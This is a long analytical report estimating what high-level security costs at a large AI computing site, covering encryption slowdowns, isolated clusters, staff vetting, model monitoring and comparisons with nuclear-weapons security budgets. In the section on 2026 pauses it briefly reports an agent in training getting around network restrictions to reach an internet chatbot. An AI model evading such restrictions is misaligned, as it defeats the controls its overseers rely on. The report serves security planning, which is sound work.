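The drop in utilization would depend on how demand varies. Suppose a developer keeps 10 percent spare capacity to handle peaks. In a shared fleet, one team's peak often coincides with another team's quiet period, so the fluctuations partly cancel. If the developer divides the fleet into *n* equal clusters with independent demand, it needs √*n* times as much spare capacity in total.

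| Separate clusters | Spare capacity needed | Extra chips compared with one shared fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 14% | 4% |
| 4 | 20% | 9% |
| 10 | 32% | 20% |

These figures are calculated, and real demand is unlikely to be independent. If all teams are busiest just before a model release, sharing chips saves little, so isolation takes little extra compute. It takes more if their peaks alternate. Suppose customers use half of a fleet, and their demand drops by 30 percent for eight hours each night. That frees 5 percent of the fleet's chip time, which research could use in a shared fleet but not across an air gap.

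Developers can reduce the loss by keeping a queue of less urgent work inside each cluster. A site that runs long training jobs and has experiments ready to fill the gaps might lose almost nothing. With two to four clusters, a loss of 4 to 9 percent is a reasonable estimate. The higher figures apply if each enclave needs its own building, which *Open Questions* leaves undecided.

Some developers may have already paid part of this cost. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and cuts entire clusters off from the internet, according to its November post. An air gap would also separate the clusters from the company's ordinary networks, but a developer that has already restructured its training around isolated clusters would have less to change.

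### Duplicate clusters

Isolation can also require duplicate equipment. The *Security Architecture Overview* calls for all outside data to stay in a separate staging area until it has passed automated screening and human review. Code for the enclaves also has to be tested somewhere, and testing code that runs on AI chips probably requires a small cluster of the same chips. No source gives the size of these clusters. At 1 to 5 percent of the main site's capacity, they would cost about $85 million to $425 million a year. Part of that would not be an added cost, since developers already test code on small clusters.

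Experiments run by AI models take place outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the wider protected network. A developer therefore needs chips in both areas, but chips that do useful research outside the enclaves are not duplicates, so only their idle time counts as overhead. Similarly, a second site kept in case the first one fails may cost little if it normally does other work, but it nearly doubles the computing bill if it sits empty.

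### Moving weights on physical media

Under the draft, the protected network may cover several sites, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. Each link between sites needs two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. These devices are cheap compared with a data center.

The rule for weight enclaves is much stricter. Each enclave must be in one facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. Transfers that would exceed the limit have to go on encrypted disks or other physical media. Even if every other defense failed, a thief with full access could extract the weights only slowly.

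The draft does not set the limit, but a limit low enough to make theft slow would conflict with training across several sites. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter. For stealing it to take a year, the limit would have to be about 32 kilobytes per second. During training, the corrections that two sites exchange are about as large as the model, so without compression a single exchange would also take a year. Ordinary training exchanges corrections at every step, or 2,880 times a day if a step takes 30 seconds.

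The *Security Architecture Overview* says that training across sites may prove infeasible under this rule. It mentions one speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, in which the sites exchange corrections once a day on physical media. Assuming secure transport in both directions costs $20,000 a day, the couriers would cost about $7 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of the bill for one large site.

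The effect on training could be far larger. If the chips waited six hours each day for the disks to arrive and load, they would lose a quarter of their time, so the same training would take 33 percent more chip time. They could instead keep training while the disks were in transit, but the two copies of the model would diverge, and the developer might need more compute to reach the same quality. Nobody appears to have tested this with a frontier model and daily exchanges, so the overhead could be anywhere from 0.1 to 33 percent on these assumptions.

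A developer whose largest run fits on one site avoids nearly all of this cost. A developer with two smaller sites could train on one and use the other for different work. No chips would need to sit idle, but the run would take about twice as long. The rule would therefore mainly affect developers that cannot get enough power in one place, and they might care more about the delay than the cost of compute.

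### What the 2026 pauses cost

OpenAI's interruptions in 2026 are the best available evidence of what it costs to stop frontier work for security. They came in quick succession:

| Start | What OpenAI stopped | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | The service that ran code for training | Back with restrictions "fairly quickly" |
| July or August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
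| August 7 | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Astra's GPU allocation down 59.2% in the following week |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold at the time. The 11-day figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post.

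The August figures are the most useful for estimating cost. While the GPU allocation of Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, The Next Web reports, the allocation of other models rose by 17.2 percent and made up for about 85 percent of the decline. These three numbers are enough to work out how much capacity each group had. If *A* is Astra's allocation before the change and *B* is everyone else's, then

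0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*,

so *B* is about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the total. Their cut came to 15 percent of all the capacity in the analysis, of which about 13 percent went to other models and about 2 percent did not.

If the same thing happened at a one-gigawatt site, the developer would lose about $4 million that week, compared with $25 million if none of the capacity had moved to other models. The chips that switched still ran experiments or trained something, so the developer got computing it had paid for. Counting the whole 59.2 percent as a security cost would overstate the lost computing more than sixfold, even after converting that figure to a share of the total.

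Compute moved to other work can still be worth less to the developer. If the replacement work was half as valuable as the Astra work it displaced, the week's loss in value would be nearly 9 percent instead of 2. The figures measure which models had the GPUs, so they don't establish whether OpenAI needed the replacement work or simply ran the next job in the queue.

Some of the capacity may also have gone to safety. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI shifted resources toward safety. The newsletter thezvi quotes chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the company had moved a lot of compute to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. The 20 percent already includes the part that went to monitoring, so adding that part to the cost of the pause would count it twice.

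The quarter share also allows a rough estimate of how much compute monitoring takes. If OpenAI had monitored all of Astra's computing with an overhead of 20 percent, monitoring would have taken about 5 percent of the capacity in the analysis. Monitoring Astra probably took less than that, since some of its allocation must have gone to updating weights, but monitoring Sol and other models would have added to the total.

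Together, the two-week and 11-day pauses lasted 25 days, or 6.8 percent of a year. If they affected a quarter of OpenAI's compute and left all of it idle, OpenAI lost 1.7 percent of its compute for the year. If 85 percent of the affected compute moved to other work, as in August, the loss was 0.3 percent. The September pause may have affected more than a quarter of OpenAI's compute, because it covered evaluation and tool use as well as training.

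When a developer abandons a training run, the compute already used on it can't be reassigned. The September pause followed an incident in which an agent in training got around network restrictions to reach a chatbot on the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not restart the affected run and will begin a new one with additional safeguards. The size of the run is not public. For illustration, a run that used a tenth of a one-gigawatt site for 30 days would have cost about $70 million, or 0.8 percent of the site's yearly bill.

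The delay to new models may well matter more to OpenAI than the compute it lost. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company says its pause hurt it competitively and that it could not know whether other developers were applying similar standards.

The same pauses would be more expensive at an SL5 site. OpenAI could reassign its chips in August because it had work on other models ready for them. A site that holds only protected models has less other work to switch to, and a suspected break-in might stop all of its models at once. Stopping all work at a one-gigawatt site for 25 days would waste about $580 million, or 7 percent of the yearly bill, before any savings on electricity. If half of the site could keep working, the cost would be 3 percent.

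OpenAI paused work in response to its own models' behavior, so those pauses belong in the total that includes that threat. But an estimate for theft protection also needs an allowance for interruptions, because a site defended against state attackers will sometimes stop work over a false alarm. OpenAI expects its staff to pause any activity that triggers a highest-priority alert if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If a similar rule stopped half of a one-gigawatt site for four hours every week, the cost on the same basis would be about $100 million a year, or 1.2 percent.

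## What do vetted staff and slower research add?

Staff security would probably add 3 to 5 percent to the yearly bill of a one-gigawatt site, assuming a developer with 5,000 employees. The percentage falls as the developer adds sites. Slower research could cost several times as much as staff security or almost nothing, depending on what the chips do while researchers wait.

### Anthropic's staffing figure

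The best starting point is AI developer Anthropic's estimate that its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard would require "roughly 5-10% of employees" to do security and security-adjacent work. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, set this standard for models with certain dangerous capabilities. In May 2024, Anthropic said the actual share was around 8 percent and that it expected the share to grow.

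Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4, from July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), no longer has a chapter on the ASL-3 security standard, where the estimate appeared, and covers the safety levels in an appendix. The 5 to 10 percent estimate is therefore better read as a planning figure from 2025 than as a current commitment.

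If 5 to 10 percent of a developer's 5,000 employees worked in security, it would have 250 to 500 security staff. At $500,000 a year each, including benefits and office space, they would cost $125 million to $250 million a year. The headcount and the cost per employee are both illustrative. A developer that uses 2 gigawatts at Epoch AI's price spends about $17 billion a year on computing, so its security staff would cost 0.7 to 1.5 percent of that. Every further 1,000 employees would add $25 million to $50 million a year to the cost of security staff.

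In general,

security staff cost as a share of compute = *s* × *N* × *w* ÷ *C*,

where *s* is the share of employees who work on security, *N* the number of employees, *w* the yearly cost of each and *C* the yearly compute bill. In the example, the whole payroll (*N* × *w*) is $2.5 billion, only 15 percent of the compute bill, so a tenth of the staff costs 1.5 percent. For security staff to cost a tenth as much as the computing, the developer would need 3,400 of them, two thirds of the company. Even at $1 million per employee, a tenth of the staff would cost only 3 percent of the compute bill.

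SL5 would take more people than ASL-3. Anthropic designed ASL-3, which is close to RAND's SL3, to stop criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks. The standard didn't cover state programs that target Anthropic specifically. It also excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and in May 2025 Anthropic widened that exclusion to all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. SL5 requires vetting and two-person rules mainly because of such insiders, so the 5 to 10 percent probably includes little of that work.

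But developers already pay for some of this. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, included several clearance levels for staff, approval by more than one person for access to weights, outside red teams (specialists who simulate attacks) and office sweeps for listening devices. Anthropic said many of its planned measures were already in place.

### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues want the developer to assign each position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure.

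| Level | Vetting | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Background disclosure form, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | The same |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and references | Also travel notification and two-person approval |
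| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The same, repeated every 13 months | Also special custodian rules and restrictions after leaving |

The vetting form is a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Monitoring increases with the SenL level, from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits to close observation of what SenL-5 staff do on protected systems.

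The employer has to review the level of every position each year and run an insider-threat program that brings together security, legal and personnel staff and can suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that companies hire facility security officers who know how to decide clearance cases. The employer also needs lawyers, because privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues list two open questions: whether those laws limit monitoring, and how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard.

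Under the strictest rule, only SenL-5 staff may enter Red Zones unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' repair technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. But Red Zones include every desk with access to the protected network. If 1,000 researchers work at such desks, the developer must either clear them all to a level meant for custodians of the weights or have them escorted all day. Clearing them all would be hard to reconcile with advice from some of RAND's experts to limit access to a few dozen people. The final standard may need a separate rule for offices.

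### Pricing the people

The following estimate covers one protected 1-gigawatt site. It assumes that moving from ASL-3 to SL5 requires as many additional security staff as Anthropic expected ASL-3 to require. All prices are assumptions.

| Item | Low ($ million a year) | High ($ million a year) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra security engineers and monitoring staff | 125 | 250 | 5 or 10% of 5,000 employees, $500,000 each |
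| Second person in server halls | 20 | 100 | 20 or 100% more site staff, from 500 at $200,000 each |
| Extra guards | 30 | 30 | 40 posts, 5 guards per post, $150,000 each |
| Red team | 25 | 25 | 50 people at $500,000 each |
| Vetting | 24 | 24 | 1,000 people at $20,000 every 13 months; 4,000 at $2,000 every 18 months |
| Escorts | 20 | 20 | 100 people at $200,000 each |
| Total | 244 | 449 | 2.9 to 5.3% of $8.5 billion |

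Staffing a guard post around the clock takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time guard works roughly 1,800 of them. A second site of the same size would double the number of guards and people in server halls, but might require few additional engineers or investigators. The total would rise to between $294 million and $579 million, or 1.7 to 3.4 percent of the bill for both sites.

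A red team of 50 can test only part of the defense, because the SL5 attacker it would imitate may have 1,000 people. A red team of 1,000 working all year would cost $500 million, more than everything else in the table.

Background checks cost little, but the delay they cause may be expensive. If the developer hires 300 researchers a year, each paid $1 million annually, and each waits three months for full access, it spends $75 million on pay while they cannot do protected work. That is three times the cost of the vetting, although new staff could do other work while they wait. The draft allows provisional access during vetting if the developer adds other safeguards.

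Pay could also rise, because many researchers would have other offers and might not want to report their travel or accept limits on their next job. Paying 1,000 people an extra $200,000 a year each would add $200 million, or 2.4 percent of the one-gigawatt bill.

Citizenship rules could reduce the number of researchers available. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that an extremely high proportion of AI companies' technical staff are not US citizens, some of them perhaps irreplaceable in critical positions. Thiergart considered US clearance procedures too slow for the industry and wanted a new system open to foreign staff who pass its checks. Excluding non-citizens might barely change the payroll, but the protected projects would lose their work.

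Government help with vetting has become more likely since then. According to Just Security, which analyzes national security law and policy, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with personnel vetting as one form of support. But a week later, the government imposed the licence requirement on foreign access to Anthropic's models, then lifted it on June 30. A developer planning its workforce for 2028 has to allow for both government help with vetting and restrictions on foreign access.

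### How much would isolation slow research?

Working behind an air gap could slow research a lot, because each restriction lengthens the time it takes to find out whether an idea works. Today, AI researchers can try an idea on the newest model within hours, install software from the internet and ask colleagues on other teams for advice. Behind an air gap, they might need approval to run an experiment or bring in software. They might also need approval to take out results, since a large set of them could reveal information about the weights. And they would see less of what other teams had learned.

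Thiergart expects the strict separation of information used in US classified programs to have "prohibitive productivity costs" at AI companies, but does not estimate them. Moving engineers next to remote data centers would also be extremely hard, because engineers do not want to live in the desert. The draft standard avoids that problem by allowing secure offices in cities.

Protecting research methods as well as weights would make the slowdown worse. RAND points out in a later report on protecting algorithmic insights that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Keeping it secret means restricting how most of a developer's researchers communicate, whereas the developer can keep its weights on a few systems.

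The main reply is that the developer can run its own AI tools inside the secure network. An AI company has an advantage over an ordinary defense contractor because it makes some of the best coding tools itself. Under the draft standard, protected models are already expected to run experiments there. Programmers in military and intelligence agencies also routinely work on isolated networks, so complex software can be developed in isolation.

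This reply is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. Experiments that only need answers from a model can run in the wider secure network. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, needs the weights, so it has to happen in a weight enclave. The draft bans interactive coding there, so a researcher could not change a line of code and immediately see the result. Much safety research depends on examining the most capable models, so it may slow down more than ordinary product development. Using tools from other companies would also be harder, because each supplier would have to agree to a version that runs without the internet and the developer would have to find computing capacity for it.

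How much research slows also depends on when the developer moves to an isolated network. If it moves years before it needs SL5, it can find out what annoys staff and fix it, for example by opening a secure office near where many of them live. In an emergency, it will probably just ban working from home.

In 2024, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, described the measures for ASL-4 as a rough upper limit on what the company could adopt "without heavily interfering with our research and deployment efforts". He was stating an expectation and gave no measurement. His statement suggests that SL5 would interfere heavily with this work if it is stricter than ASL-4.

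Since then, Anthropic has reported that ASL-3 "did prove feasible" after it activated the safeguards in May 2025. That is mildly encouraging, but ASL-3 excludes the attackers that would require the most disruptive measures, so it hardly tests Bowman's limit. Anthropic has also changed its position on acting alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Aschenbrenner illustrated the same competitive problem with his unmeasured 10 percent slowdown.

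### Counting a 20 percent delay

Suppose an experiment takes five days, three to run and two to interpret. Security adds a day of approvals and restricted analysis, so the cycle takes 20 percent longer. Each experiment then uses 20 percent more chip time if the chips stay reserved for the team throughout, but no more than before if other jobs can use them when the experiment finishes running.

The table shows the cost at a one-gigawatt site that spends half of its computing on such experiments.

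| What the chips do during the extra time | Extra cost per year | Share of an $8.5 billion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $0.85 billion | 10% |
| Work worth half as much | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| Equally valuable work | None | 0% |

The developer also pays for the extra time researchers need. If 1,000 researchers at $1 million each need 20 percent more time for the same work, that costs $200 million, or 2.4 percent of the bill. The cost is lower if they can work on a second experiment while they wait for the first. The earlier estimates already include any delay from encryption or from idle chips in separate clusters, so it should not be counted again.

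Keeping the chips busy does not bring the results forward. A ten-month project would still take twelve months, and the developer might want to buy enough computing power to make up the difference. A simple model shows how much that could take. Suppose research progress is proportional to

*R*^α × *C*^(1 − α),

where *R* is the amount of work researchers get done, *C* is computing power, and α measures how much progress depends on the researchers. If every task takes 20 percent longer, *R* falls to 1 ÷ 1.2 of its former level, and keeping the same pace requires 1.2^(α ÷ (1 − α)) times as much computing. With α at 0.3, the developer needs 8 percent more research computing. At 0.5 it needs 20 percent more, and at 0.7 it needs 53 percent more. At the half-research site, these come to 4, 10 and 27 percent of the total bill. The values of α are assumptions, and the model fails if the missing ingredient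 is a particular researcher's judgment, which extra chips cannot replace.

Automation could make approval delays more important, even as researchers' time becomes less so. If AI agents shorten the experiment cycle from five days to one, the same extra day for approval doubles the time per experiment. The draft standard partly allows for this by letting AI models run experiments outside the enclaves without full human review.

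## What do the components add up to, and which dominate?

On central assumptions, protection against theft adds about 25 percent to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site that splits its computing equally between training and running models. Monitoring the AI models for dangerous behavior raises the total to about 34 percent. Nearly two thirds of the 25 percent comes from chips that run more slowly or sit idle, and the rest comes from the building and security staff. The 25 percent estimate falls to 12 percent if every input is set to its low value and rises to 72 percent if every input is set to its high value.

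### The formula

The components combine as follows:

cost multiplier = (1 + *b* × *p*) × (1 + *m* × *k*) ÷ [(1 − *t*) × (1 − *u*)] + *f*

The security overhead is this multiplier minus 1. The first bracket adds the cost of hardening the building, and the second adds the computing that monitors use. Dividing by the two losses adds the cost of the extra capacity needed to finish the same work. The formula adds staff costs after this division because slower chips do not require more investigators or guards.

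The table defines each symbol and gives three values for it. "Measured" means somebody tested it on AI hardware, "carried over" means it comes from another kind of facility or another purpose, and "assumed" means no source gives it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | Building's share of the original bill | 10% | 10% | 10% | Assumed |
| *p* | Extra cost of a hardened building, shielded racks included | 20% | 50% | 120% | Carried over from military offices |
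| *t* | Throughput loss, training | 10% | 12% | 25% | Measured on one server; high value assumed |
| *t* | Throughput loss, running models | 1% | 3% | 14% | Measured |
| *u* | Utilization loss from isolation and stoppages | 2% | 6% | 15% | Assumed |
| *m* | Monitored inference as a share of all computing | 10% | 40% | 80% | Assumed |
| *k* | Computing used by monitors, per unit of monitored inference | 20% | 20% | 20% | Carried over from OpenAI |
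| *f* | Staff and other fixed costs, as a share of the original bill | 2% | 4% | 8% | Assumed, partly carried over from Anthropic |

The building's added cost, as a share of the total bill, depends only on the product of *b*, the building's share of the bill, and *p*, its security premium. A 10 percent share with a 50 percent premium gives the earlier best guess of 5 percent, as does an 18 percent share with a 28 percent premium.

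The high value for training is for a job spread over many servers. It adds an illustrative 20 percent slowdown for the network between servers to the 13 percent measured inside one server. The run therefore takes 33 percent longer, which cuts its throughput by about a quarter.

The central estimate of utilization loss includes 4 percent more chips to make up for splitting the fleet into separate clusters, 1 percent for a test cluster and 1 percent for false alarms. The high estimate includes 9, 5 and 3 percent, respectively. The low estimate includes nothing for splitting the fleet, on the assumption that the developer always has spare work queued in each cluster.

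The low staff figure applies to a developer with two protected sites, and the high one includes higher pay for researchers who accept the restrictions.

### What the formula simplifies

The formula treats the two losses as independent, so a site that loses 7.5 percent of its throughput and 6 percent of its useful chip time keeps 0.925 × 0.94, or 87 percent, of its output. In practice, the losses could overlap if jobs that wait for encrypted data would have waited for something else anyway. Complete overlap would lower the central total with monitoring from 34 percent to 27 percent. The losses could also reinforce each other, for example if slower jobs are harder to fit around planned stoppages. Adding the two losses instead of multiplying the remaining shares would give a total of 35 percent.

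Replacement capacity incurs the full cost of a hardened site, so a 5 percent building premium adds about 6 points to the total. The formula also assumes that the monitors run on the protected chips and are slowed equally, which is reasonable because they read the internal activity of protected models. It ignores the electricity saved when chips are idle, but this barely changes the result because electricity is only 7 percent of the bill.

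Epoch AI's estimate of the site's yearly cost, on which this calculation is based, assumes that the site draws all its power from the grid. A developer worried about sabotage might want its own power plant, which would add a cost that none of the inputs here include.

The formula also leaves out the costs of delay estimated earlier, such as chips that wait for accreditation, secure chips that arrive a generation late and research slowed by approvals. A developer can avoid much of this by planning early, so these costs reflect how it moves to SL5 more than what SL5 costs to run.

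### Low, central and high cases

For the mixed site, the throughput loss is the average of the values for training and running models: 5.5, 7.5 and 19.5 percent. The central calculation without monitoring is

1.05 ÷ (0.925 × 0.94) + 0.04 = 1.248.

Monitoring multiplies the 1.05 by 1.08, which raises the overall multiplier to 1.344. On a bill of $8.5 billion, the overhead is $2.1 billion a year without monitoring and $2.9 billion with it.

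| Site | Monitoring included? | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half training, half running models | No | 12% | 25% | 72% |
| | Yes | 14% | 34% | 98% |
| Training only | No | 18% | 31% | 84% |
| | Yes | 19% | 39% | 105% |
| Running models only | No | 7% | 19% | 61% |
| | Yes | 10% | 31% | 92% |

Training is more expensive to protect than inference because encryption slows it more. Monitoring narrows the gap because it applies mostly to inference. In its three cases, the calculation assumes that monitored inference makes up 5, 30 and 60 percent of the work at a training site, and 15, 50 and 100 percent at a site that runs models. The 100 percent figure is hard to support, because nobody has published a rate for monitoring ordinary customers. According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the 20 percent monitoring cost reflects internal research.

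The high cases are also less likely than they may appear, since they require every input to turn out badly at the same site. If the errors are independent, combining the individual deviations as the square root of the sum of their squares gives a rough range of 18 to 49 percent for the mixed site without monitoring and 24 to 62 percent with it. But some errors are probably correlated. For instance, a developer that has to use many small enclaves would have more idle chips and more expensive buildings.

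### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the mixed site's central total of 34 percent, which includes monitoring. The second column shows how far the total would fall if that row's component cost nothing. The other columns show how the total changes when one input goes from its low to its high value and the rest stay fixed.

| Component | Fall in total if free | Total at low value | Total at high value | Difference |
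|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput loss | 10 points | 32% | 54% | 22 points |
| Utilization loss | 8 points | 29% | 48% | 19 points |
| Monitoring | 10 points | 27% | 44% | 17 points |
| Building and shielded racks | 6 points | 31% | 43% | 12 points |
| Staff and fixed costs | 4 points | 32% | 38% | 6 points |

Lost chip time dominates on both measures. If security neither slowed the chips nor left them idle, the total would fall from 34 percent to 17 percent. Monitoring also uses chips, and together with slowdowns and idle time it accounts for about three quarters of the overhead.

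The order of those three could easily change. Most of the range for throughput comes from the assumed penalty for training across many servers. Without that penalty, the total at throughput's high value would be 43 percent instead of 54, and utilization would become the largest source of uncertainty. Utilization also has the least evidence behind it. Asad and Grunseid published tests of encryption on real chips, and OpenAI published a rate for monitoring, but the utilization figures come from a simple model of how varying demand leaves chips idle.

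Staff costs rank last in every version. Doubling them would add 4 points, less than a developer would lose if utilization fell from 90 to 85 percent. These results are specific to a large site. At 100 megawatts, the yearly bill would be about a tenth as large, but the investigators, red team and guards might cost nearly the same, so staff could well become the biggest item.

### Lost chip time against building costs

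A throughput loss adds more to the bill than a building premium of the same percentage, because it reduces the output of the whole site while the premium raises the price of only one part. On the earlier figures, a 10 percent throughput loss adds 11 percent to the bill, and a 50 percent premium on a building that makes up 10 percent of the bill adds 5 percent. The premium would have to reach 111 percent to cost as much as the throughput loss, or 62 percent if the building makes up 18 percent of the bill.

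Lost speed therefore costs more than the building for training, but not always for running models. With well-tuned software, encryption adds only about 3 percent to the cost of running models, which is less than the central estimate for the building. Losing another 6 percent of chip time to idleness brings the combined cost to nearly 10 percent, which is more than the building. But if the developer kept the site busy and its software efficient, the building could be its largest security expense apart from monitoring.

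The building also matters more to the initial decision than its share of the cost suggests, because shielding is hard to add to a finished hall. A developer can turn on encryption later, change its software, or buy more chips if the slowdown proves serious. At a one-gigawatt site, a building premium equal to 5 percent of the yearly bill corresponds to about $3 billion of construction, which the developer must commit before anyone has measured the slowdown there.

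### Hardening only the systems that hold weights

The overhead falls a lot if a developer hardens only the systems that hold weights. The table applies the central estimates for the building premium, throughput loss and utilization loss to part of the site's computing, and keeps staff costs at 4 percent. It leaves out monitoring.

| Share of computing that is hardened | Overhead for the whole site | Staff costs as a share of the overhead |
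|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 14% | 28% |
| 20% | 8% | 49% |
| 10% | 6% | 66% |

Staff costs go from the smallest component to the largest as the number of racks falls from 7,000 to 700, because a vetting program and a red team cost about the same at either size.

The figures in the lower rows are somewhat too low because separating a fifth of the chips from the rest still prevents the two groups from sharing spare capacity. Under the same simple model of demand, this would require about 3 percent more chips across the whole site. The 8 percent overhead includes only about 1 point for this, so the corrected figure would be about 10 percent.

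The draft SL5 standard falls between the extremes. It confines encrypted computing to the weight enclaves but calls for the whole protected network to be in shielded Red Zones. If a fifth of the computing is in enclaves and the building premium applies to the entire site, the overhead would be about 14 percent, including the extra spare capacity.

Hardening only a fifth or less of a site is plausible where most experiments use smaller models, but not where the site mostly serves the developer's best model. A developer that also wants to protect its research methods would save much less. Monitoring costs would not fall in proportion to the hardened share, because agents outside the enclaves also need monitoring.

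### Security spending on nuclear weapons

Existing government programs offer a check on these totals. The closest comparison with a detailed public budget is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. It defends against some of the same attackers, and its budget lists most security spending separately.

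NNSA asked Congress for $27.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2027. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* breaks down the security part of that request.

| Item | $ million | Share of weapons budget |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | 689 | 2.5% |
| Alarms, barriers, drone defenses and similar systems | 251 | 0.9% |
| Vetting, information security, nuclear material accounting, planning | 365 | 1.3% |
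| Cybersecurity | 450 | 1.6% |
| Total | 1,755 | 6.4% |

The total is 6.8 percent of the rest of the weapons budget, which is how security overhead is defined here. NNSA is also requesting $587 million to transport weapons and nuclear material in guarded convoys. Counting that as security raises the overhead to 9.3 percent. The request also includes $485 million for ordinary information technology, which appears under the same heading as cybersecurity but mostly isn't a security cost.

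These percentages are well below the central estimate of 25 percent for an AI site, but they cover roughly the building and staff items alone, which together add 9 percent before any chip losses. The NNSA budget has no line for work that takes longer because of security. When a technician waits for an escort or a second authorized person, pay for the lost hour appears under warhead production. An AI site has the same kind of loss in its chips, where it is easier to measure and much more expensive.

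Most hardened buildings are also missing from the security budget lines. NNSA has requested money for an office at Los Alamos National Laboratory with 323 workstations, at least 80 percent of them for classified work. The building will cost $90 million, or about $280,000 per workstation and nearly $2,000 per square foot, and is listed under infrastructure rather than security. At that price, secure offices for 1,000 AI researchers would cost about $280 million instead of the $220 million estimated earlier. The difference is less than 0.1 percent of a one-gigawatt site's yearly bill, but it suggests that the trade figures for secure offices may be low. The Uranium Processing Facility in Tennessee, now expected to cost $10.35 billion, replaces a building that fails modern standards for construction, nuclear safety and security. Its budget doesn't list the cost of security separately.

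The security share also differs widely between NNSA's sites. The agency's main security program takes 13 percent of the weapons budget at the Pantex Plant in Texas, which assembles warheads, but only 2.7 percent at Los Alamos. The program spends similar amounts at the two sites, $180 million at Pantex and $161 million at Los Alamos, but Los Alamos has a budget more than four times as large, part of which is for building a new plutonium facility. An estimate based on Pantex's share would therefore be about five times as high as one based on Los Alamos's.

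Growth also lowers security's share of spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), the weapons request is 35 percent higher than the amount enacted for 2026, while the main security program would grow by only 5 percent. Security and cybersecurity together would fall from 7.9 percent of the weapons budget to 6.4 percent. Congress may not agree to the increase, since a House committee has approved 17 percent less than NNSA requested overall. But AI developers can expect the fixed part of their security costs to shrink as a share of spending in the same way, because their programs can expand faster than the number of gates they have to guard.

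### Why the nuclear budget is a poor guide for AI

NNSA's sites employ about 60,000 people, so the weapons budget is roughly $460,000 per worker, about $29,000 of which goes to security and cybersecurity. A developer with 5,000 employees and one gigawatt of computing spends $1.7 million per employee on computing alone. If it also spent $29,000 per employee on security, the cost would be $146 million a year, or 1.7 percent of its computing bill. If it instead spent the same share of its computing bill on security as NNSA spends of its weapons budget, the cost would be about $580 million, four times as much.

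The cost of guards, investigators and security officers grows with the number of people, doors and sites. NNSA's spending follows this pattern because guards account for more than half of its main security program, and staff account for about 86 percent of the cybersecurity money for its sites. An AI site has few people and an enormous amount of expensive equipment, so security staff cost little relative to the equipment, but any loss of output is very expensive. Applying a percentage from a labor-heavy program to an AI developer will therefore tend to overstate its security staff costs and omit lost output, its largest security cost.

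NNSA's unit costs are a better guide here than its percentages. It spends about $310,000 a year on each of its more than 2,200 guards, including training, weapons and vehicles, which is about twice the $150,000 assumed in the staff estimate. At that rate, 200 guards would cost $62 million instead of $30 million and add 0.4 percent to the bill. NNSA's budget line for personnel security, which covers the administration of clearances and badges, comes to $1,400 per worker a year. The earlier vetting estimate allowed $4,800, so it does not look too low.

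Transport is harder to compare. Shipping encrypted disks between AI sites would cost about $7 million a year on the earlier assumptions, while NNSA wants more than 80 times as much for its convoys and their aircraft and armored trailers. Encryption should justify the difference, because it makes a stolen disk useless without the key, which it cannot do for a warhead. If governments demanded nuclear-style convoys for model weights anyway, the cost could reach 7 percent of a one-gigawatt site's bill.

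### What classified information costs to protect

Model weights are information, so the government's spending on protecting classified information might seem a better comparison. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the US classification system, put the government's cost at $18.39 billion for fiscal year 2017. Protecting classified computer systems took $6.59 billion, or 36 percent. Security management and planning took 30 percent, physical security 14 percent and personnel security 12 percent. Defense contractors spent another $1.49 billion.

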